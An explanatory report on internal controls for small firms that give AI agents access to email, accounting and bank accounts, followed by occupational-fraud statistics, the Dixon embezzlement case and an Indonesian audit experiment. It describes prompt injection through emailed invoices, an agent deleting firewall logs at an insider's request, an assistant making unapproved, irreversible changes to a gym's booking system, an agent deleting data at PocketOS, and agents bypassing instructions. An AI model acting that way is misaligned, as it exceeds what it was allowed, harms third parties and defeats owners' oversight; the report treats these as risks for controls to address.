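# Internal controls for small organizations deploying powerful AI agents

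## Internal controls and AI agents: the basic ideas

Internal controls are the rules, checks and technical limits that prevent, detect or reverse errors and misconduct in an organization. Most are mundane, such as a second signature on large checks, a locked stockroom, or a bank statement that goes to the owner before anyone else opens it. Accountants and auditors developed them for human staff. Organizations now also give office work to AI agents, which are AI models that take actions through software tools, such as sending email, paying bills or changing files. It is not yet clear how well the existing controls work for agents. Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain warned in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that arrangements made for governing people do not always carry over to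 agents.

Suppose one employee keeps the books at a five-person firm. She opens suppliers' invoices, pays them from the firm's bank account, enters the payments in the accounting software and, at the end of each month, compares the accounts with the bank statement. The owner trusts her and rarely looks. Then she moves to customer work, and the owner connects an AI agent to the firm's email, accounting software and bank account and tells it to do what she did. The agent now has broad access, meaning permission to act in several important systems or to do anything within one of them. The employee had broad access too, so the firm still has the same weakness.

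### Four duties and a false invoice

Auditors split the handling of money into four duties. Authorization is the decision to make a payment. Custody is control over the asset, here the power to move money out of the account. Record-keeping is entering the transaction in the books. Reconciliation is comparing the books with an independent record, usually the bank's, and explaining any difference. Segregation of duties means dividing these duties among different people so that no one person can both take an asset and hide the theft.

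Suppose the bookkeeper invents a supplier, Harbor Office Supply, and writes a $4,800 invoice from it with her own bank account number. She approves the invoice, sends the money, and records the payment in the books as office supplies. At the end of the month, she compares the books with the bank statement. Both show $4,800 paid to Harbor Office Supply because she wrote the entry to match the payment, so nobody comparing them would find a discrepancy.

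If the owner had approved the invoices, he might have asked what Harbor delivered. If someone else had sent the payments or kept the books, that person would at least have seen an unfamiliar name with no matching delivery. An outsider who reconciles the accounts only by comparing amounts will find that they agree, and will catch the theft only by asking for the invoices and looking up the payees.

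Auditors call this a fictitious vendor scheme. *Segregation of Duties* (2019), a guide for small local governments from the Office of the Washington State Auditor, describes a variant in which the clerk leaves a real supplier in place and changes only the bank account number. The office's remedies include having a manager approve each new vendor and comparing vendors' addresses with those of employees. Its model of well-separated duties needs four people, and even then the person who adjusts the accounting records also reconciles the bank account. The 2025 edition of *Federal Internal Control Standards*, which the US Government Accountability Office sets for federal agencies, acknowledges that two employees acting together can defeat the separation of duties.

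The false invoice can work even if the agent has no desire for money. A stranger can email the Harbor invoice to the firm, and an agent that holds all four duties may pay it, book it as office supplies and report at the end of the month that everything agrees. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a worse, hypothetical case: an organization gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and an attacker breaks into a minor tool connected to it. The attacker can then alter contracts and approve payments with the agent's permissions. Discovery is delayed because the logs show a trusted agent doing its usual work, so the attacker doesn't need to make the effort to hide the fraud that a dishonest bookkeeper would.

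### Blocking, noticing, undoing

A preventive control blocks a bad action. The five-person firm could use dual approval, which requires two separately authorized approvers for a payment or other action. For example, the bank could hold any transfer above $1,000 until the bookkeeper and the owner have each approved it from a separate login. A detective control reveals a bad action afterwards, such as the owner's Friday review of the week's bank transactions. A corrective control undoes the harm, for example by restoring a deleted customer list from last night's backup.

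GAO sorts controls by timing into preventive and detective, and says correction must follow detection. The value of a detective control therefore depends on how quickly the problem is corrected. An owner who reads the statement in March but doesn't call the bank until May has gained little. GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls first, because they are generally the most cost-effective and work well against fraud. Where a manager cannot put one in place, GAO advises strengthening the detective controls and running them sooner.

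Five people can seldom divide four duties for every process. A check that an organization uses because it cannot separate duties is called a compensating control, and the standard example is the owner reading the bank statement. The Office of the Washington State Auditor has a plan for an accounting department of one. The clerk processes the invoices and prepares the checks. A second person, perhaps an elected official or an outside accountant, reviews the supporting documents, approves the invoices, then signs and mails the checks. That person also sees the bank activity directly, either online or on an original statement mailed by the bank, so the clerk cannot edit it first. The office advises that an organization can divide the duties as far as its staff allows and cover the gaps with oversight. It says a small city with a single accountant cannot divide them among its accounting staff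 at all and has to concentrate on oversight, such as reviews and approvals by the mayor, a qualified council member or a paid contractor.

The University of Florida's *Compensating Controls*, advice for the university's own departments, ranks compensating controls as a last resort. These checks typically come after the transaction is complete, and investigating an error and recovering the money takes more effort than preventing the loss. The university therefore asks a compensating control to go beyond the requirement it replaces. Some of its small units have swapped reconciliations with each other, an inexpensive arrangement that two small firms could copy.

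The low ranking of compensating controls fits reviews better than it fits controls that act before the money leaves. The Office of the Washington State Auditor lists several of the latter: a second approver for electronic payments, a bank limit on how much one person can wire, and a separate account that holds only enough for the approved payments. These take little work for a small staff. The office also warns that some banks do not look for the second signature on two-signature checks, so a check with only one signature could still clear.

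### Instructions and technical limits

The same gap between a rule and its enforcement matters more with an agent, starting with how the agent gets into the firm's accounts. The crude way is to give it the owner's username and password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the internet standard behind many "connect your account" buttons, describes the problems with sharing a password. The outside software has to store the password and can do everything the owner can, and the owner cannot restrict it to some of the data or to a period of time. To shut out one program, the owner has to change the password, which shuts out all the others too.

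The standard replaces the password with an access token, a stored digital key that lets software act in an account without a person logging in. Say the owner wants the agent to read invoices in the accounting software:

1. The agent's software asks for access, and the owner logs in directly with the accounting service, so the agent never sees the password.
2. The owner approves the request, and the service issues a token that carries a permission scope (the set of actions and data that the token allows) and a lifetime.
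3. The agent's software presents the token when it asks for data or tries to change something. The service checks the token and refuses whatever falls outside its scope.

An agent cannot use a token with the scope "read invoices" to pay an invoice. This protection is limited by the scopes the software offers, however. The Washington auditor's office notes that some financial software has no adjustable permissions, so a user gets access to everything or nothing. An agent's access may also continue after its token expires. The standard allows for a second credential, called a refresh token, that software can use to get a new access token when the old one expires, so an agent that the owner connected for a trial in spring may still have access in autumn.

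A written instruction to an agent can fail where a limit set at the bank would hold. Suppose the owner tells the agent, "Never pay more than $500 without asking me." The agent's model reads that sentence along with emails, invoices and web pages, and will usually comply. But if it misreads the situation, or a later text leads it to make an exception, the payment goes through because the bank doesn't enforce the instruction. A $500 limit at the bank would stop the payment in either case. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may bypass even system-level instructions in pursuit of a goal, and recommend constraints that agents cannot override. In one of their scenarios, a company lets an agent write anywhere in its file systems so that it can install security patches. An insider asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the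 logs because its permissions allow it and nothing checks whether the insider is authorized to request the deletion.

In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report of an AI assistant that made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym permitted. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list, which its user had not explicitly approved and the assistant could not reverse. The booking system evidently did not fully enforce the gym's limit on advance bookings.

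A technical limit also has to be beyond the agent's reach. If the agent's login can change the bank's payment limit, the limit restrains the agent no more than an instruction would. COSO, the accounting bodies' committee whose control framework GAO's standards follow closely, gives a bookkeeping example in *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026). An agent matches transactions to records, posts an entry by itself only when its confidence in the match exceeds a tested threshold, and sends the rest to a person. Several people must approve any change to the threshold, and the change is logged. COSO also separates the power to configure an AI system from the authority to approve its output. The five-person firm needs this rule for its employees as much as for its software, because an employee who alone sets up the agent and alone reviews its payments can run the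 Harbor scheme through it.

The six agencies advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to grant them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. Connecting an agent to a bank account goes against this advice, and an owner who has done so needs a way to measure the exposure.

### Maximum loss

Maximum loss is the most an agent could cost the organization before someone notices and stops it. It starts from the cash or data within the agent's reach. A cap can lower it, early discovery can lower it, and so can anything the firm is able to reverse. For money that leaves through payments, the arithmetic is roughly:

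maximum loss = the smaller of (cash within reach) and (daily cap × days until discovery) − amount the firm can recover

If an account holds $60,000 and has no cap on payments, an agent can send all of it in minutes, so the maximum loss is $60,000 whether the owner checks the account daily or monthly. If the bank limits payments to $2,000 a day, the maximum loss is $14,000 with a weekly check and about $2,000 with a daily check. Frequent review therefore does little to limit losses from a fast agent unless a cap slows the payments. Using a separate payment account with $5,000 in it limits the loss to $5,000 however rarely the owner checks it, provided the account has no overdraft and no automatic top-up. When estimating the maximum loss, a cautious owner assumes no money will be recovered unless the bank has promised to return it.

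The same three questions apply to data, but the answers are less clear-cut. If an agent deletes data, as happened at PocketOS, the firm can restore it from a backup, provided the agent cannot delete the backup too. Disclosure is irreversible because the firm cannot take back a customer list that a stranger has copied. An agent that sends email in the firm's name can also make promises to customers or suppliers, and the cost of those promises is not limited by any bank balance.

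The measure doesn't include how likely a loss is. This is a weakness when the owner has to decide how much trouble a control is worth, so GAO asks managers to weigh likelihood as well as size. But it also makes the measure practical for a small firm, which can check its account balance but has no good way to estimate how often its agent will go wrong.

### Where the agent is not a bookkeeper

The comparison between agent and employee breaks down in several places, and each one puts a traditional control in doubt.

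The most obvious difference between AI agents and employees is speed. A bookkeeper who steals usually needs months of false invoices to take a large sum, so a monthly review can interrupt the theft. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners caution that agents can work faster than humans can monitor them. The owner's review, the control that small offices rely on most, may therefore come too late to limit the loss.

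An agent also has no fear of dismissal, because it has no job or reputation to lose. GAO points out that controls deter people when they make detection and prosecution more likely, and that effect is missing here. The Washington auditor's office tells managers to watch staff for financial pressure and changes in lifestyle, but an agent has no debts and shows neither sign. The office also suggests a background check and a bond, a kind of insurance against an employee's dishonesty, for anyone who both processes and authorizes payments. Neither has a ready equivalent for software. How much of the benefit of checking on people comes from catching them, and how much from their knowing that someone checks?

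The Washington office recommends mandatory annual leave for finance staff, with a colleague doing their work while they are away. A fraud scheme that needs constant attention can be discovered during that week. An AI agent doesn't take leave, but its owner could switch it off for a week each year and have a person do its work. Owners who bought an agent to save labor may not be willing to do this.

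An agent is also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone places text in an email, web page or file and the agent wrongly treats it as an instruction. People fall for fraudulent emails too, so the weakness is not wholly new. But the agent in the five-person firm reads strangers' messages as part of its job and can also make payments. The firm therefore needs to know which limits still hold when an outsider is in effect giving the agent orders.

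Finally, a small firm that could never afford a second bookkeeper can add a second agent for very little money, which looks like a way to segregate duties. The six agencies suggest having a second agent check new tasks against policy and requiring several agents to approve actions of moderate risk, with a human added when the stakes are high. COSO mentions comparing the output of independent models, though it also observes that automation scales errors as easily as good work. Two employees have to conspire to defeat a control that depends on both, but two copies of one model may make the same mistake just because they read the same planted text. It is therefore unclear whether a second agent counts as a second person.

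## Fraud losses in small organizations: the 2026 survey of 2,402 cases

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, has the largest collection of figures on what trusted employees take. Its studies, the first published in 1996, cover occupational fraud, in which people use their jobs to enrich themselves by deliberately misusing their employer's money or property. This includes the bookkeeper who submits an invoice from the invented Harbor Office Supply, but not a stranger who emails the same invoice. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries, about 43% of them from the United States and Canada.

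ACFE collected the cases through an online survey of certified fraud examiners between July and September 2025. Each examiner described the largest occupational fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, then answered questions about the thief, the victim and the method. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. ACFE received 10,276 responses and could use 2,402 of them. Most of the examiners (59%) worked in-house, 22% worked for firms that investigate for clients, and 17% worked in law enforcement.

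The median loss was $104,000, and the median fraud went on for 12 months before anyone detected it. A quarter of the cases cost $22,000 or less, and a quarter cost $600,000 or more. A few very large frauds raised the mean to $1,457,000, fourteen times the median, so ACFE mostly reports medians.

### Do small organizations lose more?

ACFE states in its key findings that small businesses have the highest median losses of any size of organization. This is correct by headcount, but the margin is only $3,000. The median loss was $126,000 at organizations with fewer than 100 employees and $123,000 at those with 10,000 or more. The two groups in between had medians of $110,000 and $100,000.

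| Victim organization | Lowest quarter of losses, up to | Median loss | Highest quarter of losses, from | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 employees | $30,000 | $126,000 | $500,000 | $1,307,000 |
| 10,000 or more employees | $25,000 | $123,000 | $900,000 | $1,522,000 |
| Revenue under $50 million | $20,000 | $100,000 | $444,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Revenue of $1 billion or more | $30,000 | $145,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,773,000 |

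The most expensive frauds cost large employers more, and the smallest employers had the lowest mean loss of the four headcount groups. Sorting the same cases by revenue also reverses the ranking of the medians, with a median loss of $100,000 in the smallest group and $145,000 in the largest. Organizations with revenue under $50 million made up 37% of the cases, but those with fewer than 100 employees made up only 22%, so many low-revenue victims had at least 100 employees.

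Chance could easily account for a $3,000 gap. The smallest group has 459 cases with a usable loss figure, and those losses vary widely. If they follow a log-normal curve, a common shape for sums of money, the margin of error around $126,000 runs from about $100,000 to $160,000. That range assumes a random sample, which this is not. ACFE says in the body of its report that median losses did not vary significantly with organization size.

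Earlier editions do not consistently show higher median losses at small organizations. The Journal of Accountancy's *Report finds big fraud problems for small businesses* (2018) gives the same median loss, $150,000, for small and large businesses in the 2016 edition. In the 2018 edition, the median was $200,000 for businesses with fewer than 100 employees and $104,000 for the rest. In ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2022* (2022), the organizations with the fewest employees again had the highest median, at $150,000. The wide gap in 2018 may not have held everywhere. CPA Canada's *Know the red flags of occupational fraud to protect your business* (2019) put the median at US$200,000 for small Canadian companies and only slightly lower for larger ones.

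Academic studies that adjust for other differences between organizations also disagree. *Organisational susceptibility to fraud and theft* (Barnes and Webb, 2007) used British data and found that, after adjusting for organization type and industry, larger organizations were more susceptible to theft and fraud and a typical incident cost them more. Holtfreter's 2008 analysis of 128 frauds at American nonprofits, as summarized in *Why Bad Things Happen to Good Organizations* (Harris, Petrovits and Yetman, 2015), found larger losses at smaller organizations. Holtfreter drew her cases from ACFE surveys, while Barnes and Webb studied a different country and mix of organizations, so both results may be right for their own samples. An owner can't conclude from any of this that a small firm will lose more dollars to a dishonest employee than a large one.

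### Loss as a share of revenue

The case for worrying about small organizations is much stronger when the loss is set against what the organization earns. Take one median fraud at a firm with $2 million in annual revenue and one at a company with $1 billion:

small firm: $126,000 ÷ $2,000,000 = 6.3%

large company: $123,000 ÷ $1,000,000,000 = about 0.01%

Relative to revenue, the small firm's loss is roughly 500 times as large as the large company's. For the two to be equal, the small firm would have to lose only about $246. If the small firm keeps a tenth of its revenue as profit, the fraud takes 63% of a year's profit. When cases are sorted by revenue, the median losses are 5% of revenue for the small firm and 0.0145% for the large company, a ratio of about 345, so the choice between the two ways of sorting makes little difference here.

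The calculation counts one fraud at each organization, but a company with thousands of employees probably has several at once. The large company would need about 500 median cases to lose 6.3% of its revenue. The examiners estimated that organizations lose 5% of revenue to fraud each year, which would be $50 million at that company, or about 400 median cases. That estimate is professional opinion, and the Journal of Accountancy (2016) reported the same round number ten years earlier.

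*An analysis of the victims of occupational fraud* (Peltier‐Rivest, 2009) compared losses with victims' actual sales, using ACFE's 2006 survey of Canadian cases. The median loss was 0.3% of annual sales, but the mean was 9% because a few victims lost a large part of the year's sales while most lost little. Smaller organizations were more likely to have losses that were large relative to their sales.

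ACFE found that 56% of victim organizations recovered nothing, 29% recovered part of the loss and 15% recovered all of it. This supports the cautious choice to assume no recovery when estimating maximum loss.

### How the money leaves a small organization

Some kinds of theft are much more common in small organizations. Billing schemes, in which an employee gets the employer to pay a false or personal bill, appeared in 28% of ACFE's cases with fewer than 100 employees and 18% of the rest. Check and payment tampering, such as forging a signature or changing the payee, appeared in 18% against 8%. Skimming, the theft of incoming money before anyone records it, appeared in 17% against 6%. Corruption and the theft of goods were about as common in both groups. (A case can involve several schemes, so the percentages overlap.)

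A person who holds several financial duties, as the bookkeeper did in the Harbor billing scheme, is well placed to carry out any of these three schemes. Skimming is even harder to find in the accounts. If a customer pays $600 in cash and an employee pockets it without recording a sale, the books and the bank statement still agree because neither includes the $600. Only a record from outside the accounts, such as the appointment diary or the stock count, would show that a sale took place.

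Check and payment tampering had the highest median loss of any kind of theft in the survey, at $114,000, followed by billing schemes at $90,000. The median loss from skimming was $45,000. Thieves in accounting departments caused a median loss of $164,000, compared with $104,000 for all cases. ACFE attributes accounting's large share of the cases to the department's broad access to assets and financial records.

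The typical billing scheme took about $6,400 a month and lasted 14 months. At the Harbor price of $4,800, that is four false invoices every three months. A firm with $2 million in annual revenue takes in about $167,000 a month, so an owner who only glances at the totals could miss a theft of this size for a long time. A firm that keeps $60,000 in the bank can lose $90,000 this way because customer payments keep refilling the account. The maximum loss from a slow theft therefore depends on all the money that will pass through the account before discovery, not only on today's balance.

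Frauds that lasted longer had higher median losses. The median was $40,000 for frauds caught within six months, $100,000 for those that lasted seven to twelve months, and $1,115,000 for those that lasted more than five years.

### The gap in controls

Small organizations have far fewer controls than large ones. ACFE asked the examiners which of 18 anti-fraud controls the victim had when the fraud occurred, and each of the 18 was less common at organizations with fewer than 100 employees. The table lists five of them and compares the median loss and duration of fraud with and without each one, across organizations of all sizes.

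| Control | In place, under 100 employees | In place, 100 or more | Median loss with / without | Median duration with / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | 41% | 79% | $84,000 / $186,000 | 10 / 18 months |
| Proactive data monitoring | 17% | 58% | $70,000 / $150,000 | 9 / 16 months |
| Surprise audits | 16% | 52% | $74,000 / $149,000 | 8 / 16 months |
| Job rotation or mandatory vacation | 8% | 32% | $65,000 / $128,000 | 8 / 12 months |
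| Hotline for reporting fraud | 24% | 85% | $100,000 / $150,000 | 12 / 17 months |

Management review means that a manager regularly checks transactions and accounts. Data monitoring means searching the records for odd patterns, such as two suppliers with the same bank account. In a surprise audit, someone examines the books, cash or stock without warning, so a thief has no time to hide the evidence. Job rotation and mandatory vacation temporarily give a thief's work to someone else.

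Management review doesn't require a separate department. At a five-person firm the owner can do it, yet 59% of the small organizations had no management review. The gap is widest for hotlines, but small organizations also need a way to receive tips. Tips led to the discovery of 43% of all the frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method. The Journal of Accountancy reported that in the 2018 edition, tips uncovered 44% of frauds at larger businesses but only 29% at small ones. A small office has fewer colleagues to notice fraud, and the person who answers the phone may be the one committing it. Customers supplied 21% of tips in 2026 and vendors 11%. An unpaid supplier will complain whether a bookkeeper or an AI agent sent the money elsewhere, but the complaint is useful only if it reaches the owner rather than a mailbox that the bookkeeper or agent manages.

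Missing controls are one explanation for small firms' losses, and the thief's rank is another. According to the Journal of Accountancy, owners and executives committed nearly 29% of the frauds at small businesses in the survey's 2018 edition, against 16% at larger ones. They also steal more. In 2026 the median loss was $475,000 for frauds by owners and executives, compared with $50,000 for those by ordinary employees. In a two-partner firm, a review by the partner who is stealing achieves nothing. A larger share of frauds by owners and executives would raise the small-business median even if the other controls were identical.

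### Which thefts reach an examiner

A fraud enters the survey only if it comes to light, the victim involves a certified examiner, and the examiner saw nothing bigger in the period. Each condition removes small thefts, which is one reason the table can't be used to estimate what a control saves or to conclude that a surprise audit saves $75,000.

The filter may also work differently at large and small organizations. Suppose a large company and a group of small firms suffer the same five thefts, of $5,000, $20,000, $60,000, $150,000 and $400,000. The large company employs an examiner who investigates all five, so its median loss is $60,000. The small firms have to hire an examiner and do so only when a loss exceeds $50,000. Only three of their thefts are recorded, and the median is $150,000, two and a half times the large company's, although the thefts were identical. ACFE's data fit this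 pattern slightly, since the 25th percentile loss is $30,000 for the smallest organizations and $20,000 to $25,000 for the others. But each examiner submits only their largest case, and an examiner at a large company may have dozens to choose from, which would raise the reported losses of large organizations. The net effect is unknown.

Surveys of owners give an idea of what is missing. The University of Cincinnati's *Surprising Survey* (2014) describes a survey of 314 Cincinnati small-business owners by Jay Kennedy, then a doctoral student in criminal justice. Employees had stolen from 64% of the businesses, and only 16% of the victims had told the police. The thefts of cash ranged from $5 to $2 million and averaged $20,000, which is below the 25th-percentile loss of $30,000 for small organizations in the ACFE survey. About 61% of the thefts were continuing schemes, which lasted 16 months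 on average. Kennedy said that thefts were generally discovered by luck, as when someone covering for a thief on vacation noticed something odd.

The smaller figure lowers the burden on small firms, but a fraud can still take a much larger share of revenue from a small firm than from a large one. A $20,000 theft is 1% of revenue at a firm that takes in $2 million, about 80 times the share that a median fraud takes from a company with $1 billion in revenue.

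Large thefts go unreported too. *A View from the Top* describes the owner of an insurance firm, interviewed for Kennedy's dissertation, who lost several hundred thousand dollars to a friend of more than 15 years and did not prosecute because he knew the man's wife and children. Other owners thought a theft too trivial to report or doubted that the police would help. One company in the University of Cincinnati account secured a conviction for the theft of $200,000, but the court ordered the thief to repay $50 a month, a rate at which the debt would take 333 years to clear.

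Thefts that never reach an examiner may also differ in kind. Kennedy (2018), in *Asset misappropriation in small businesses*, studied 125 thefts at 102 small businesses that had not hired a certified examiner. Some types of theft were more common in these cases than in cases from small businesses that had hired one, and others were rarer. ACFE's mix of schemes is therefore a more reliable guide to the frauds that small organizations investigate than to all the frauds they suffer.

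*Economic Crime Survey 2024* (Shah, Cleary and colleagues, 2025) covers a random sample of 3,477 British businesses with employees, so it isn't limited to cases that fraud examiners investigated. The results are weighted to represent the whole country. The average victim lost £2,090 to fraud in a year, including the cost of staff time. Micro and small businesses lost an average of £1,960, and medium and large ones £4,890. These losses are much smaller than ACFE's, mainly because the survey counts every kind of fraud, including failed attempts that cost a business only some staff time. An AI agent that handles a firm's invoices would encounter the two most common kinds. Fake invoices had reached 11% of businesses, and 7% had encountered fraud in which someone tricks a business into changing a payee's bank details.

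Random sampling has the opposite weakness, since an embezzlement that ruins one firm in several thousand might not appear in the sample at all. A British government analysis, *Economic and social cost of fraud 2023 to 2024*, cautions that the survey may have missed rare frauds with very high costs, and that it could count only the incidents that businesses had detected and were willing to disclose. The British survey is better evidence than ACFE's cases of what an ordinary year looks like, but worse evidence of how bad a fraud can get.

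### Controls that come together

The other difficulty is confounding, where a third factor influences both of the things being compared. An organization that does surprise audits probably also has management review, data monitoring, trained staff and a competent finance director. Its lower losses could come from any of these, and the survey's simple comparison counts all their effects as the effect of the audit.

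The controls on ACFE's list may not be the cause of the lower losses associated with them. Organizations with a code of conduct had a median loss of $100,000, compared with $200,000 for those without one. Surprise audits are associated with the same 50% difference, even though a code of conduct doesn't detect fraud. A code may deter some employees, but it seems more likely that the 12% of victims without one were badly run in other ways too. Employee support programs were associated with 36% lower losses but no difference in how long frauds lasted, which is also hard to explain as the effect of a control that detects fraud.

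The percentages also cannot be combined. If management review, data monitoring and surprise audits each independently cut losses by about half, an organization with all three would lose about a tenth as much as one with none. Large organizations are two to three times as likely as small ones to have each control, but their median losses are similar. Either the three controls largely overlap, or large organizations have so much more to steal that it offsets the protection.

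Peltier-Rivest and Lanoue (2015), in *Cutting fraud losses in Canadian organizations*, used a regression on Canadian ACFE data to estimate the link between losses and each of six controls while holding the others constant. When tested one at a time, hotlines, fraud training, surprise audits and internal audits were each associated with lower losses. When all six controls were tested together, only hotlines and surprise audits remained statistically significant, with median losses 54% and 69% lower, respectively. In Holtfreter's study of nonprofits, which did not include surprise audits, hotlines were the only control consistently linked to smaller losses. Barnes and Webb found no effect of management controls on the amount lost.

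These results give some reason to prefer surprise audits and an easy way to report suspicions over, say, a background check, but they are still biased because the data include only detected thefts. Suppose a surprise audit uncovers a $10,000 theft that would otherwise have stayed hidden. The case enters the data and lowers the median loss for organizations with surprise audits. An identical theft at an organization without them may stay hidden, so it doesn't lower the median for that group. A control that finds more small thefts will therefore seem to make thefts smaller, even after adjusting for the other controls.

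A survey of victims also cannot measure the frauds that a control prevented. Harris and colleagues point out that a control might stop many thefts and still have no connection with the size of those that happen. They could study prevention because the US tax authority has required charities since 2008 to disclose any significant theft or unauthorized use of their assets. They matched each charity that disclosed a theft between 2008 and 2012 with a similar one that did not, for a total of 1,528 charities, and compared how the two groups were run. Charities with an outside audit, monitoring by lenders or government grantors, and in-house rather than contracted management were less likely to have disclosed a theft. Better oversight should also uncover more thefts, which would tend to hide this result, so the finding is more persuasive than a comparison of losses among victims.

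This evidence has limits for a small organization. A charity must disclose a theft only if it exceeds $250,000, 5% of its receipts or 5% of its assets, so one with $2 million of each need not disclose a theft of $90,000. Charities that attract lenders and government grants may also have already been better run, in ways that matching on public records cannot capture. To separate the effect of a check from the effect of the kind of organization that adopts it, researchers need an experiment that assigns checks at random.

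## Checks on a person who holds every duty: the Dixon embezzlement and two field experiments

An economist ran a field experiment on checks in village road projects in Indonesia, and a study of theft in American restaurants comes close to being one. Both measure the average effect of a check. A long embezzlement in Dixon, Illinois, shows in more detail how checks fail when one person holds every financial duty, and what finally worked.

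Rita Crundwell became comptroller of Dixon, a city of about 16,000 people, in 1983. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Dixon Comptroller Rita Crundwell Sentenced To Nearly 20 Years* puts her thefts between 1990 and 2012 at $53.7 million, or about $3,400 per resident. Her salary had reached $80,000. PBS Wisconsin's *Kelly Richmond Pope, "All the Queen's Horses"*, a documentary about the case, reports that she made the deposits, kept the ledgers, prepared and signed the checks, moved the city's investments and reconciled the bank accounts. She also collected the city's mail.

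### The secret account

In December 1990 Crundwell opened a bank account in the city's name that she alone controlled. She called it RSCDA, for Reserve Sewer Capital Development Account, which sounded like one of the city's real funds. A former manager at Fifth Third Bank, which later held the account, testified that opening a city account requires a valid resolution. CPA Practice Advisor (2013) reported that nobody had presented one.

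The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* sets out how the money moved, and the FBI agent who investigated her, Garry (2012), in *Criminal Complaint*, adds details from the bank records:

1. The state paid Dixon's share of taxes into a money market account at US Bank. Crundwell phoned the bank and had it wire money to the city's other accounts, mainly one called the Capital Development Fund.
2. She wrote a check on that fund to "Treasurer," signed it as treasurer, and deposited it in the secret account.
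3. She made up an invoice from the State of Illinois so that the city's auditors would see a reason for the payment.
4. She paid her own bills from the secret account, including credit cards, vehicles and the upkeep of her horses.

On September 8, 2009, for example, she moved $350,000 from two city accounts through the Capital Development Fund into the secret account, using an invoice for a sewer project that the state had supposedly completed. The same day she passed $225,000 of it to her horse business to cover a check she had already written for a horse named Pizzazzy Lady. The U.S. Department of Justice counted 159 false invoices, while PBS Wisconsin reports 179. As in the Harbor scheme, the thief had produced the paperwork that supported the payments.

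She started by stealing $181,000 in 1991 and reached $5.8 million in 2008. Over the last six years her thefts averaged 28% of the city's budget, according to FindLaw's *United States of America v. Rita A. Crundwell*, the appeals court opinion that upheld her sentence of 19 years and 7 months. Crundwell told other officials that the economy was weak and that the state was late with its payments. The city cut its street department from nine people to six.

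### What the auditors had in front of them

The Star Tribune's *Minneapolis accounting firm CliftonLarsonAllen will pay Illinois city $35M* reports that Clifton Gunderson, an accounting firm that later became part of CliftonLarsonAllen, had audited Dixon since 1988. Two of its employees testified that the firm did not verify the projects on Crundwell's invoices, according to Shaw Local's *Dixon to recoup $40 million* (2013). Some invoices lacked the state's emblem or proper contact details. In a deposition shown in the documentary, a field auditor agreed that asking the city engineer down the hall one question would have exposed the fraud. The appeals court thought the spot checks that auditing standards require should have found the fraud long before 2012.

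The firm was also too close to the person it was checking. It prepared the financial statements that it then audited, and one partner testified that it handled the city's bills and payroll and cut checks. Its Dixon office also prepared Crundwell's personal tax returns. For 2005, it recorded more than $300,000 of income for which she had supplied no documents.

It is less clear what the auditors knew about the secret account itself. The city's lawyer said the auditors had several times received bank confirmations that listed it. He also accused the bank of leaving it out when auditors asked about all the city's accounts. Both claims could be true if they refer to different years.

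The bank, CliftonLarsonAllen and a smaller audit firm settled the city's lawsuit for $40 million. The bank did not admit liability. The city paid about $10.3 million of that in legal fees, and the sale of Crundwell's assets brought in roughly $10 million. Dixon therefore got back around three-quarters of the stolen money, without interest, but only because it had a bank and a large audit firm to sue.

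### One request to the bank

In 2011 Crundwell took 12 weeks of unpaid leave on top of four weeks of vacation. Her absences exposed nothing for years because she had arranged for a relative or a city employee to collect the mail and set hers aside, including the statements for the secret account. The city clerk, Kathe Swanson, needed bank statements to prepare the monthly treasurer's report. On Crundwell's instructions, Swanson normally phoned the bank and read out a list of the ones she wanted.

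In October 2011, with Crundwell away, Swanson was short of time and asked for all of the account statements. One was for an account she had never heard of. It showed three deposits in September totaling $785,000, along with 84 checks and 40 withdrawals, Garry reported. When the mayor asked whether the account might belong to some project, Swanson replied that she had looked at everything and could not connect it to anything the city was doing, according to Shaw Local's *Dixon mayor, clerk endured 6 months of silence* (2012). The mayor took the statement to the FBI on November 18. Agents spent five months tracing the money before they arrested Crundwell, who stole another $1.5 million in that time, by one investigator's estimate.

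The appeals court wrote that the statement reached the mayor by accident, whereas the Justice Department credits Swanson, the employee who asked for it. Her account fits both versions, since she requested every statement to save time, not because she suspected anything.

The check worked because the evidence came straight from the bank, outside Crundwell's control, and the person reading it was doing part of Crundwell's job and knew the city's accounts well enough to see that one did not belong. Neither condition had been enough by itself. Swanson had prepared the report several times before, but from a selection of statements that left out the secret account. The auditors, if the city's lawyer is right, had confirmations from the bank but did not ask anyone at the city what the account was for.

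Outside evidence also has to reach someone who will not simply ask the suspect to explain it. Eighteen months before the arrest, the city manager of neighboring Sterling wrote to ask why Dixon had a huge deficit when his own city, similar in population and budget, had a surplus. Dixon officials puzzled by the numbers generally asked Crundwell to explain them. Something similar happened in Morton, Washington, where one clerk-treasurer processed payments, wrote checks and reconciled the bank accounts. When state auditors questioned a $2,400 check she had authorized to herself, the mayor told them it was an approved loan. The city lost more than $900,000, according to the Washington State Auditor's *Small city of Morton lost more than $900,000 over a decade*.

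### Announced audits in 608 villages

An owner cannot estimate from one embezzlement how much a check saves on average, and the survey associations between lower losses and surprise audits or job rotation have the biases already described. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, avoided those biases by randomly assigning audits among 608 Indonesian villages. Each village was about to surface a dirt road with a government grant, typically of about $8,800. The local officials in charge could steal by billing for rocks they never bought or for work that villagers did unpaid.

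A village normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Olken randomly chose some subdistricts and, after the grants were settled but before building began, had the villages there told that an audit was certain. This gave him 283 villages with a certain audit and 325 without. To estimate independently what each finished road should have cost, he had engineers dig ten holes in it and work out how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, while surveyors collected local prices and wages. He also built four short test roads to learn how much material normally disappears during construction. The missing money was the gap between what a village reported spending and what its road should have cost.

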